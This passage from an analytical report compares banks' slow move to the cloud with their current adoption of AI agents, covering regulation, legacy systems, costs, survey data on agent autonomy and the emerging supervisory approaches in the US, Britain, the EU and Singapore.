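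Banks also had to adapt to each clarification. A British bank that began a long migration in the summer of 2016 had worked under three successive regulatory texts by the end of 2019. FinTech Futures' *Outsourcing to the cloud* described the 2017 recommendations as an expansion of banks' compliance requirements, but also noted that cloud providers had started to accept their part in helping customers comply. Explicit rules probably helped most in contract negotiations. Some American banks told the Treasury that they found audit rights harder to obtain than European banks did, because the EBA required European banks to have them.

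### Old software, skills and money

A program written for a mainframe often depends on that machine's operating system and file formats, and on neighbouring programs that hand it data in a fixed order every night. A bank usually can't copy such a program to a cloud server and expect it to work. The Treasury listed five options, in rising order of effort:

1. Move the application as it is, known as "lift and shift".
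2. Make small adjustments so that it benefits from the cloud.
3. Modify the code substantially.
4. Rewrite the application from scratch.
5. Retire it and use a different product.

Some American housing finance firms found, after they had started, that they could move only a few of their applications to the cloud unchanged and had to modify the rest extensively. A bank with thousands of applications therefore has to decide separately about each one, and the core banking system is among the hardest. One bank told Pinsent Masons and FRIL that it expected its modernisation to take about ten years.

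Vendors' old software matters too, because many smaller banks rent their core banking system from a specialist vendor and can move it only when the vendor does. The Treasury found that vendors both hastened and delayed the move to the cloud. Many had stopped selling versions that run on a bank's own machines, which forced banks into the cloud. But one vendor was building its new products in the cloud while keeping older ones, such as back-office processing and cheque imaging, on its own premises.

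Skilled staff were also scarce. Every institution that discussed this with the Treasury had to retrain people or hire new ones, because experience with a bank's own systems doesn't transfer easily to the cloud, and experience with one cloud provider doesn't fully transfer to another. Banks also found cloud engineers harder to keep because they can work in any industry. Even large banks had backlogs in checking the providers' constant updates. Small banks often relied on consultants, whose mistakes they might not notice until it was too late. Prosecutors in the Capital One case said the intruder had found about 30 similar errors among Amazon's customers, so after 2019 a bank with too few cloud engineers had a good reason to move slowly.

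Many banks saved less than they had hoped. One person told Pinsent Masons and FRIL that references to cost savings eventually disappeared from the strategy documents. The main cause is that a bank pays for both systems during the move. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a bank spends £100 million a year on a data centre. Of this, £70 million goes on the building, mainframe licences and permanent staff, and stays the same until the site closes. The other £30 million falls in proportion to the work moved to the cloud. Running everything in the cloud would cost £80 million a year.

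| Share of work moved | Data centre, fixed | Data centre, variable | Cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £70m | £30m | £0m | £100m |
| Half | £70m | £15m | £40m | £125m |
| All, site still open | £70m | £0m | £80m | £150m |
| All, site closed | £0m | £0m | £80m | £80m |

The bill rises with each application that moves and drops only when the site closes. Real data centres can shrink in stages, so the penalty is usually smaller than this. But a bank that means to keep its mainframe may never close its data centre, so it makes sense for it to move only the applications that would benefit in ways other than saving money. Capital One closed all its data centres, so it could get whatever savings there were.

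Poor data quality was probably the smallest of these obstacles, though the people interviewed by Pinsent Masons and FRIL complained about it a lot. Their complaints were mostly about AI, because models give strange answers when given poor records. Bad data makes a move to the cloud less rewarding, and cleaning it up takes time, but a bank can move bad records about as easily as good ones. Internal politics seems to have slowed the move more. Interviewees described technology teams that protected the old systems they knew how to run, business and IT departments that blamed each other, and staff who were tired of change.

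### Finance compared with other sectors

If regulation were the main reason banks moved slowly, less regulated industries should have moved to the cloud faster over the same years. This is hard to check because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, leaves the financial sector out of its regular survey of businesses' cloud use, and consultants rarely ask banks the same survey questions as, say, retailers.

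Australia offers a partial comparison. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business Use of Information Technology* (2017) reports that 31% of all businesses paid for cloud services in 2015–16. The bureau's *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2021) reports 42% in 2017–18 and 55% in 2019–20. Among businesses with at least 200 staff, the share rose from 60% to 81% over the same four years. On the S-curve from the previous section, going from 31% to 55% in four years gives k = 0.25, which means adoption would take nearly 18 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The figures for large businesses give almost the same speed.

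Most of these businesses had no financial supervisor, yet they did not adopt the cloud quickly. Over 90% of American banks had something in the cloud in 2021, compared with 81% of large Australian businesses a year or so earlier. This makes it hard to argue that rules kept banks out of the cloud altogether, but it does not show that regulation did no harm, because the countries and dates differ and banks have always spent heavily on technology.

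The reasons Australian firms gave are more favourable to the other view. In finance and insurance, 22% of businesses said the risk of a security breach limited their use of cloud, against 11% in wholesale trade. Uncertainty about where their data would be was a limit for 16%, and lack of knowledge for 13%. Across all industries, lack of knowledge was the most common answer, at 18%. Financial firms worried more about the things their supervisors ask about. They may also have worried because criminals want their data, and 22% of them had suffered a security incident that year, the highest share of any industry. Many of them were small firms such as brokers, so the answers are limited evidence about banks.

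These figures measure only the breadth of banks' cloud use. Spending is a rough measure of depth, and it hints that banks lagged. Gartner, a research firm whose figures the Treasury cited, put worldwide spending on public cloud at $220 billion in 2016 and $411 billion in 2021, and expected nearly $600 billion in 2023. That is growth of about 13% a year through 2021 and 21% a year in the forecast. Euro-area banks raised their spending on cloud outsourcing by 13.5% in 2024, about the same as the earlier rate and well below the forecast one. One would expect latecomers to grow faster than everyone else while they catch up. The comparison is rough, since the years don't match and Gartner's last figure was a forecast.

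### Strict and lenient countries

American supervisors are generally neutral about which technology a bank uses, but many other countries are stricter. China in effect prohibits American cloud services by requiring firms to store data locally or use local providers. Some global firms told the Treasury that adopting cloud consistently across countries was practically impossible, so they ran several small deployments or separate strategies for home and abroad. International insurers had generally adopted the cloud more in their American operations than elsewhere, partly because of the difference in rules. The insurers' experience is the best evidence that strict rules slow adoption, because the same companies operated under different supervisors.

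Having to satisfy several countries' rules is mainly a problem for international groups. A purely domestic bank has one set of rules to satisfy, and American domestic banks did not move their core systems to the cloud even though their rules were lenient. Many of those systems still run on mainframes.

European countries could have provided a better test. When the EBA collected national rules in 2015, about half the countries had a specific framework for cloud, including France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. The rest, including Germany, Denmark and Ireland, applied their general outsourcing rules. If specific rules either reassured banks or frightened them, banks in the two groups should have moved at different speeds. Checking this would require comparable adoption figures for each country's banks in those years, which don't seem to exist.

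### Rules against old systems

Some banks that stayed out of the cloud altogether told the Treasury that contracts, skills and doubts about meeting regulatory requirements had put them off. A few institutions also face rules that current technology can hardly satisfy. American exchanges and clearing houses, which settle trades between financial firms, must be able to restart their critical systems within two hours of a widespread disruption. No institution that the Treasury interviewed could run core operations on several public clouds at once, so these firms can't count on switching providers in time. Many clearing and settlement systems have stayed on the firms' own premises, and one firm planned to keep a data centre that could run its operations for 30 days if its cloud provider failed.

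When Pinsent Masons and FRIL asked financial firms to rate the barriers to cloud, 33% rated old systems as important, 33% data security and 22% regulatory compliance. The study drew on more than 30 businesses, but probably only 18 people answered these questions, because every percentage it reported is close to a multiple of one eighteenth. If so, six people chose old systems and four chose compliance, a gap too small to show which mattered more. The more useful finding is that only a minority thought either was an important barrier by 2025. Still, a third of the same respondents did not want to move payments, and 28% did not want to move core banking.

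New banks give a cleaner test, because they have to follow the rules but have no old software. Monzo and Starling, two British app-based banks, received their first licences in 2016, when the FCA was still worried that its rules were unclear. Both built their core systems on Amazon Web Services, under the same two regulators as the large British banks. The Treasury also found a small number of American banks and credit unions that ran entirely on public cloud. These examples suggest that the rules were not the main obstacle to running a core system in the cloud.

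Supervisors demand less of a small new bank than of a bank whose failure could disrupt the whole economy, which probably accounts for some of the difference. But Capital One was already a large bank when it committed fully to the cloud under much the same rules as Bank of America, and it continued the move even after it was fined.

The two causes also reinforce each other, so any exact split between them is artificial. To satisfy a supervisor, a bank has to show that it understands what a system does, what depends on it and how the bank would recover if the move went wrong. This is mostly paperwork for an application that its engineers wrote three years ago, but for a 40-year-old ledger whose programmers have retired, the bank may first have to work out what the program does. It would need to do that to move the ledger safely even if no supervisor asked.

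## How far AI agents have got in banks

Most British financial firms that completed a detailed survey by their regulators already use AI agents, but hardly any give them broad autonomy. The Bank of England ran the survey with the FCA and published it as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had deployed any with broad autonomy.

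Agents are therefore roughly where the cloud was in 2021, present in most firms but handling little of the work, and they got there much faster. At the start of 2025, 11% of large American companies across all industries told the consulting firm KPMG that they were deploying agents. By the third quarter the share had passed 40%, CIO Dive reported.

The share of financial firms with deployed agents ranges from 18% to 80% in surveys since late 2025, mostly because the surveys differed in who answered and what counted as an agent.

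### Why the surveys disagree

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has explained its method in the most detail. Its survey had 628 respondents, including 352 financial firms, of which 203 are fintechs (technology companies that sell financial services) and 149 are traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The Centre circulated a web questionnaire through partner organisations, direct contacts and LinkedIn, and respondents filled it in between October 2025 and January 2026. The survey does not count chatbots that only answer questions as agents.

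Each firm placed itself on a scale that ran from very limited use through exploring, piloting and scaling to "transforming". For agents, 29% were only running pilots and 23% had reached scaling or beyond. Many people quote the combined 52% as the adoption rate. The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), fairly described these firms as "already experimenting".

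Fintechs led traditional institutions by 57% to 45%, and almost all of that lead was in pilots. A third of fintechs were piloting agents, against 24% of traditional institutions. Some 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions were at the scaling stage or beyond, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

The survey is weak evidence about large banks, because about 37% of the financial firms had roughly 50 staff or fewer and only 19 of the 352 had more than 50,000. Firms took part voluntarily and assessed themselves, and the Centre warned that enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. Just over half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in agents. By contrast, the large American banks in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026* (2026) expected to spend an average of $177 million each over the following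 year. Both groups may be answering honestly, since a lender with 30 staff may well consider its use of agents scaled once it has bought a ready-made one to sort its inbox.

KPMG found 41% of those banks scaling or deploying agents in the first quarter of 2026 and 47% piloting them. In the second quarter 39% were deploying agents, according to KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026), and in July 51% were piloting them, according to Cyber Daily's *51% of banks boosting productivity with pilot AI* (2026). EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reported much lower figures from a poll that American Banker conducted for SoundHound AI, which sells voice-based AI. In that poll, 18% of banking leaders were actively deploying agents and 33% were testing them. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, found that 21% of financial institutions had agents in production. The Cloud Security Alliance,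 a non-profit, put the share of financial firms with deployed agents at 62%.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Deployed | Piloting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Banker | Late 2025 | Banking leaders | 18% | 33% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | Financial firms worldwide, many small | 23% | 29% |
| NVIDIA | Published 2026 | Financial institutions | 21% | Not comparable |
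| KPMG | First quarter 2026 | Large American banks | 41% | 47% |
| KPMG | Second quarter 2026 | Large American banks | 39% | 51% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Published June 2026 | Financial firms | 62% | Not known |
| Bank of England and FCA | Published October 2026 | 105 regulated British firms | 80% | 14% planned within a year |

The lowest three figures agree fairly well. The American Banker and Cambridge figures also nearly match once pilots are included, at 51% and 52%, although their respondents were quite different. Around a fifth of financial firms therefore probably had agents in regular use at the turn of the year.

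KPMG's figures are probably higher because it polls only organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and bigger firms have more departments that might use an agent. If each department independently has a 1% chance of using one, the chance that a firm with n departments has at least one agent is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That comes to 18% for a firm with 20 departments, 39% with 50 and 80% with 160. On average, agents have reached 1% of departments in all three firms, but a survey that counts firms with any agents would make the largest look more than four times as advanced as the smallest. The effect is weaker in practice because departments copy each other, but it is still a reason to expect high figures from big banks.

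The 80% figure for Britain includes agents that only support a person's decision. It also covers only the 105 firms that completed the regulators' full survey, with its detailed questions about agents, out of 196 that responded. If none of the other 91 had agents, the share among all respondents would be 43%. The true share is surely higher, since 86% of respondents used AI of some kind, but it could be well below 80%.

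Some of the difference must also be real growth, because the British survey came out about nine months after Cambridge finished collecting answers, but it is hard to say how much. Deployment at the banks KPMG surveyed didn't rise between the first two quarters of 2026. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) then found that by the third quarter the share of all large American organisations building, testing or deploying agents had risen from 53% to 62%, and the share with systems of several cooperating agents from 6% to 25%.

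### What firms let agents do

The word "autonomy" causes as much confusion as the word "agent". CIO Dive reported from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey that 93% of the firms with agents, or 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. In the British survey, 22% of firms had agents with "conditional autonomy", meaning that a person must approve certain actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous ones. The larger figure most likely includes agents that still need a person's approval before doing anything important, so it is weak evidence that most financial firms have handed decisions to machines.

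The British categories fit the four levels of autonomy reasonably well:

| Level | Closest finding among the 105 British firms |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent drafts | 80% use agents for decision support |
| 2. The agent acts after approval | 22% have agents that need approval for certain actions |
| 3. The agent acts unattended on internal work | 46% have agents that carry out actions within predefined rules |
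| 4. The agent acts unattended on customers' money or credit | At most 9% use agents, or plan to within a year, for any one sensitive activity, such as making trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes |

An agent that needs approval for certain actions does the others alone, so the 22% fall partly in level 2 and partly in level 3. Some of the 46% may also be using agents on matters that affect customers. The 9% figure includes plans, and an agent that initiates a payment may still have to wait for someone to release it, which would make it level 2. But the 9% limit applies to each activity separately, so the share of firms planning at least one of them could be somewhat higher. Even with these uncertainties, level 4 is rare.

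Firms have some reason to understate their agents' freedom to supervisors and overstate it to vendors and investors, so the 2% they reported to supervisors may be too low. But other evidence also suggests that firms limit what AI can decide. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater among those that do not let AI decide trades. These firms have plenty of money and engineers, and software already executes much of the world's trading, so they are holding back by choice.

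Large American banks keep people involved too, though sometimes not at every step. In KPMG's first-quarter poll, 76% planned to manage the risk over the next six to twelve months by having a person check an agent's output without overseeing each action or decision, and 67% had identified high-risk uses where agents are not allowed to make decisions on their own. Checking the output works well for a report that nobody has acted on yet, but less well when an agent has changed customer records along the way, because the harm may have happened before anyone checks.

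### Agents that write code

Agents have got furthest in programming. When Cambridge asked financial firms about their uses of AI, software engineering was the most mature, with 42% of firms having fully deployed it and another 33% piloting or developing it. Those figures cover every kind of AI help for programmers, including tools that only suggest the next line, so fewer than 42% of firms will have fully deployed coding agents by then. The British regulators found that coding agents and general office agents were the most widespread types of agent.

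A coding agent receives a task, such as fixing a fault in a bank's mobile app. It searches the program's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if a test fails. A programmer then reads the change and decides whether to accept it. Banks needed few new controls to allow this, since they already reviewed and tested the work of human programmers. An agent's mistake does little harm if somebody catches it before the code goes live, and engineers can often reverse a bad change within minutes. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the mistake is harder to put right, because the customer may give up.

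This is level 2 work, and it depends on the reviewer. Cambridge warned that AI produces so much code, so quickly, that traditional manual reviews are increasingly ineffective. Suppose a bank's programmers each reviewed five changes a day and now review 50. The bank still has an approval step, but many changes will go through without anyone thinking about them, which is closer to level 3. TSB's failure in 2018, which did not involve AI, showed that faulty internal software can hurt customers badly.

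Coding is ahead of other uses, which makes the general surveys harder to interpret. A bank where every programmer uses an agent and no one else does would count as an advanced adopter in all of them, even though its customers would notice, at most, more frequent improvements to its app.

### Agents that deal with customers

In Britain 16% of the firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% used them or planned to within a year. Cambridge found that 74% of firms used AI in customer support, but that figure includes pilots and ordinary chatbots.

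Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling, which had used agents mainly in the back office, were working with the FCA in December 2025 on trials with retail customers. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected early consumer products to arrive "in earnest" at the start of 2026. The 16% suggests that they did arrive, though at a minority of firms. Messages to customers can range from a reminder that a card is about to expire to a refusal of a refund, and only the refusal would be level 4.

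BMO, a large Canadian bank, promoted "agentic card servicing" when it published its results in December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). Card servicing usually means jobs like replacing lost cards, changing limits and handling disputed payments. Sending out a new card saves somebody a phone call, but an agent that rejects a dispute is making a decision about the customer's money. The 10% rise in income is not evidence that the agents work, since a bank's income depends far more on interest rates and bad loans than on how it runs its card helpline.

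### Agents for bankers and compliance staff

BMO is also helping to develop an agent for staff. FIS, which sells software to banks, chose BMO and the smaller Amalgamated Bank as its first partners on the project. The agent gathers evidence from a bank's core systems, compares it with known patterns of suspicious activity, and passes the riskiest cases to human investigators. FIS planned to offer it to other banks in the second half of 2026.

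Deutsche Bank has a similar project for monitoring its own traders. It is working with Google Cloud on a language model that looks for anomalies in orders, trades and market movements, according to Bernd Leukert, the bank's head of technology. Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026) reported in February that Goldman Sachs is looking at agents for the same purpose. Surveillance suits agents because it involves reading an enormous number of records, most of them innocent. A false alarm wastes an investigator's time, but a missed case is worse, and the bank may never learn of it. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of an agent's performance. A better test would be to plant known cases of misconduct in the data and count how many the agent finds.

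Cyber Daily reported in July 2026 that agents at Morgan Stanley, the American investment bank, would start sending financial advisers reminders and recommendations about their clients. The adviser still talks to the client, so this is level 1.

JPMorgan Chase announced the most ambitious plan, which was to introduce agents later in 2026 that would carry out tasks across several software systems, working for an hour or two without frequent human intervention. According to Particle's *JPMorgan Chase to Deploy Long-Running Autonomous AI Agents in 2026* (2026), executives justified the plan by saying that models had become better at reasoning and staying on course, and could now write code and operate a browser or a desktop computer. The bank also thought it was close to solving the problems of security and governance.

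An agent that works independently for two hours does not necessarily have much authority. One that reads documents for two hours and then hands a credit analyst a draft is at level 1, while one that declines a loan in two seconds is at level 4. JPMorgan could greatly expand its use of the first kind while still refusing to let AI decide trades.

Banks have announced these agents more readily than they have published measured results. For BMO's card agents, useful results would include the share of cases they finish without a person and the share of those cases that the bank later has to reopen. The first number means little without the second, because an agent can finish more cases alone by wrongly refusing more people.

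### Inflated claims and stalled pilots

In *An agentic bank?*, written for the trade publication Risk.net, Philip Alexander and Menghan Xiao (2026) argue that banks' claims about AI adoption should be taken "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no good way to gauge the return. They are right about the definition at least. A British firm could tell its regulators that it had agents acting "within predefined rules" when it had only renamed a program that was already processing invoices five years ago. Nobody knows how often this happens.

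The number of agents a bank has is also a poor measure of its progress. Simon Bullers, the Bank of England's chief technology officer, said the Bank had 2,000 agents and 5,800 employees, and expected the number of agents to rise to 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. The Bank has about one agent for every three employees, but it has not automated a third of its work. Most of these agents must be small helpers that staff use for their own tasks, and a single agent handling every card dispute at a large bank would probably do more work than all of them together.

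Some of the survey figures also changed too much in one quarter to reflect real changes at banks. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of banks in KPMG's poll that named skill gaps as a barrier to showing a return on AI rose from 16% to 92%, and the share that named difficulty in scaling rose from 17% to 86%. KPMG may have changed the question, or a different group of banks may have answered. Either way, the two-point drop in the same poll's deployment figure, from 41% to 39%, is not evidence that deployment fell.

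KPMG's figures for the second quarter of 2026 are similarly odd. About 90% of the banks it surveyed were piloting or deploying agents, while 53% of all large organisations were building, testing or deploying them. Banks may be ahead of other industries, but a gap that large is hard to believe.

The evidence that pilots are stalling is stronger than the evidence for any exact adoption rate. Among KPMG's banks, the deployed share did not grow noticeably over six months and the pilots did not thin out, as both should have if banks were turning pilots into working systems at a good pace. Most of these banks also complained about scaling. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of large financial institutions found it hard to measure the value of their AI, which makes expanding a pilot hard to justify. Of all the financial firms, 40% said that AI had raised their profits and 43% saw no change. The Centre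 noted that the people who fill in such surveys are often the ones who championed the projects, so the 40% may be too high.

Executives outside finance have seen little effect either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of firms, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Agents did not work well for most of that period, so the result is a poor guide to what they will do. It does show that AI can be in wide use while few firms see results from it. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries, found that the roughly 11% of organisations pulling ahead differed in how they built AI into their operations, not in how much they spent or how widely they had deployed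 it.

The sceptics have a weaker case against coding agents. Programmers can see whether the code works, and coding is the industry's most mature use of AI, which would be unlikely if the tools wasted programmers' time. A slow start in customer service doesn't show that agents fail there, because it is sensible for a bank to test an agent for a year before letting it handle refunds.

### An estimate of depth

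No survey measures the share of banks' work that agents do, so any estimate has to combine survey answers with guesses. One approach is to split a bank's work into three kinds and ask, for each kind, how many firms use agents and how much of that work the agents do at those firms. In the table, each kind's share of total work and the share that agents do within each firm are round-number assumptions.

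| Kind of work | Share of a bank's work | Firms using agents for it | Share agents do at those firms | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 10% | 42% fully, 33% in pilots | 50% and 10% | 2.4% |
| Other internal work | 50% | 46% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Serving customers and deciding their cases | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |

The total is 3.7%, so agents probably do about 4% of the work in banks, and two thirds of that is programming. The figure for software is the least certain, since it treats every firm that has fully deployed AI for programming as having coding agents. The 5% of firms in the last row is a guess. It is below the regulators' figure of 9%, which is an upper bound because it includes plans as well as current use.

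Less optimistic guesses give a much lower total. If agents do a fifth of the programming at firms that have fully deployed them, no programming at other firms, a fiftieth of other internal work and no customer work, the total is 1.3%. If they do three quarters of the programming at firms that have fully deployed them, a third at firms running pilots, an eighth of other internal work and a tenth of customer cases at 9% of firms, the total is about 7.5%. It would be higher still at a bank with more programmers than the table assumes. A reasonable range is 1% to 10%, though a figure slightly outside it would not be very surprising.

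A survey by Yotzov and colleagues provides one rough check on the estimate. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, nearly 4% of a 40-hour week. The match is mostly luck, because the survey covered executives in all industries and any kind of AI, and an hour with an agent may replace more or less than an hour of work.

Agents do less work unattended. Programmers still approve most code changes, at least formally, so level 3 consists mainly of the other internal work, at about 1% of the total. The estimate for level 4 is at most 0.1%, and it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That number would change noticeably if a single large bank let an agent settle all its card disputes.

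## What limits agents in banks now

Supervisors' expectations limit agents in banks, and so does the principle that a bank is responsible for what its suppliers do. Both also slowed banks' move to the cloud. Old software, the main reason core systems stayed on mainframes, limits agents much less. The strongest limits on agents hardly affected the cloud. Small errors add up over a long task, checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent, and outsiders can manipulate an agent through the text it reads. All of these limits matter most when agents make decisions about customers' money without a person checking them, which few banks allow.

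### The American guidance that leaves agents out

For 15 years American banks managed their models under guidance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve wrote in April 2011. The FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. Supervisors wanted each model to have an owner, an independent validator and regular monitoring once it was in use, which banks call model risk management. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, the validator examines the theory behind it, runs it on loans its developers did not use, and compares its predictions with what the borrowers did.

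Agents are hard to put through this process because the bank cannot see most of the data that trained a vendor's language model, and the vendor may replace the model within months. An opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, conceded that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, had asked regulators in *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) to clarify how the guidance on models and suppliers applied to AI, but it did not want a complete overhaul.

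The agencies instead excluded agents when they replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* puts generative and agentic AI outside the new version because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or code, and includes the language models on which agents run. The agencies also loosened the rest of the guidance. The law firm Orrick noted in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance is now aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, where the old threshold was $1 billion. The OCC told banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, that it would not criticise them for departing from the guidance.

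The footnote that excludes agents also tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interpreted this to mean that agents are still subject to the general expectations that apply to any bank. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices and breaches of the law. Their 2023 guidance on suppliers covers companies that sell agents, as it does any other vendor. Consumer law applies whatever technology a bank uses. A lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give her specific reasons, and a bank must investigate a disputed electronic payment within set time limits.

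The guidance still covers ordinary models when an agent uses them. Suppose a lending agent reads an application, fetches a credit score and proposes a decision. The guidance covers the model that produces the score but not the agent's use of it, although the agent is more likely to go wrong in a new way.

### Whether silence speeds banks up

The exclusion should help a bank that wants to move fast, because it no longer has to put an agent through tests designed for credit scores. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Examiners may also have less power to object than before. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October 2026 that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She feared the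 policies would obstruct oversight of AI risks.

However, a cautious bank now has no checklist it can complete and then feel safe. Examiners usually decide that a practice was "unsafe or unsound" after looking closely at it, and they look most closely when something has gone wrong. The opinion piece in American Banker predicted that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents and who challenges the results. In another opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argued that banks still have to confront the risks even if technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. Tandem, a compliance company, gives the same advice in its update for banks, *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

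Others have started to fill the gap. A framework for the financial sector, published in February 2026, sets out 230 control objectives for AI. It is voluntary, but Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicted that examiners would structure their inspections around it and ask where each control is and who owns it. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A small state-chartered bank may therefore get more specific questions about its agents than a much larger national bank.

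Law firms and compliance companies earn money from banks' worries, so their warnings deserve some skepticism, but compliance officers read them. The lack of a written standard probably speeds up the adoption of agents that draft or do internal work, especially at banks already keen to use them. It probably makes cautious banks slower to let agents make decisions unattended, because human approval is the easiest protection when the standard is unwritten. KPMG's figures, which show flat deployment in the first half of 2026, can't settle whether this is happening, because the new guidance was only weeks old.

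Banks' move to the cloud suggests that the clarity of rules has a modest effect on adoption in either direction. European supervisors admitted that unclear rules were holding banks back, but clearer rules brought no visible surge in cloud use. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC have said they will ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. That request would create no duties, and any rules that followed would take considerably longer.

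### Britain, the EU and Singapore

Britain has no separate rulebook for AI in finance and applies its general duties to agents. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The senior managers regime makes named executives personally answerable for their parts of the business. Since 2024, the PRA's principles for model risk have applied to banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles cover models with qualitative outputs and do not exclude agents. A large British bank may therefore have to put an agent through checks that an American competitor can skip.

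The FCA added its expectations for agents in November 2026, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator's main concern is agents that start moving money, arranging borrowing or investing at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of those activities need authorisation, the licence to carry on regulated business. An agent that only compares savings accounts at launch may need no licence until an update lets it transfer the money. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) pointed out that this could bring technology companies themselves within financial regulation. In the early cloud years, by contrast, supervisors reached providers mostly through banks' contracts.

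None of this is very prescriptive. The FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice, some of them from firms' trials that it oversees, in *AI in financial services* (2026). It also wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). In July the regulator was already calling for tougher AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), so the present arrangement for British banks probably won't last.

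The most relevant duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 do not apply yet. The act classes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A bank that uses a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A card-dispute agent is not on the high-risk list. An agent that only prepares loan files might also be exempt, because the act exempts narrow preparatory tasks. But that exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and it is difficult to assess a borrower without profiling them.

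Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, except where a contract requires it, the law permits it or they have explicitly agreed. Even then, they can usually demand a human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this to a credit score on which lenders relied heavily, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produced. Britain relaxed its own version of the rule in 2025. For lending, the EU is therefore the hardest of these places to run a level 4 agent, even before the high-risk duties take effect.

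Singapore took roughly the opposite approach to the United States. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises its banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would have a year to adjust once the guidelines were final. In January 2026 Singapore's media and technology authority published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries. It advises firms to limit an agent's tools and access before it starts, and to choose points at which a person must approve. A bank that followed it would have a mixture of levels 2 and 3 much like the one many British firms already use.

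### What examiners are asking

American examiners have been asking about agents since at least the middle of 2026. A Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), says the OCC and the Federal Reserve used routine examinations to make banks map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners asked about vendors, the vendors' subcontractors, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that stop a system at once, but they were not yet telling banks what to do.

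By October, three American regulators were asking banks more pointed questions about whether they used Chinese technology, used agents in cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, added that regulators wanted to know whether banks could audit an agent's decisions. It also noted that banks' controls often lagged behind their adoption, though regulators had issued no binding new rules.

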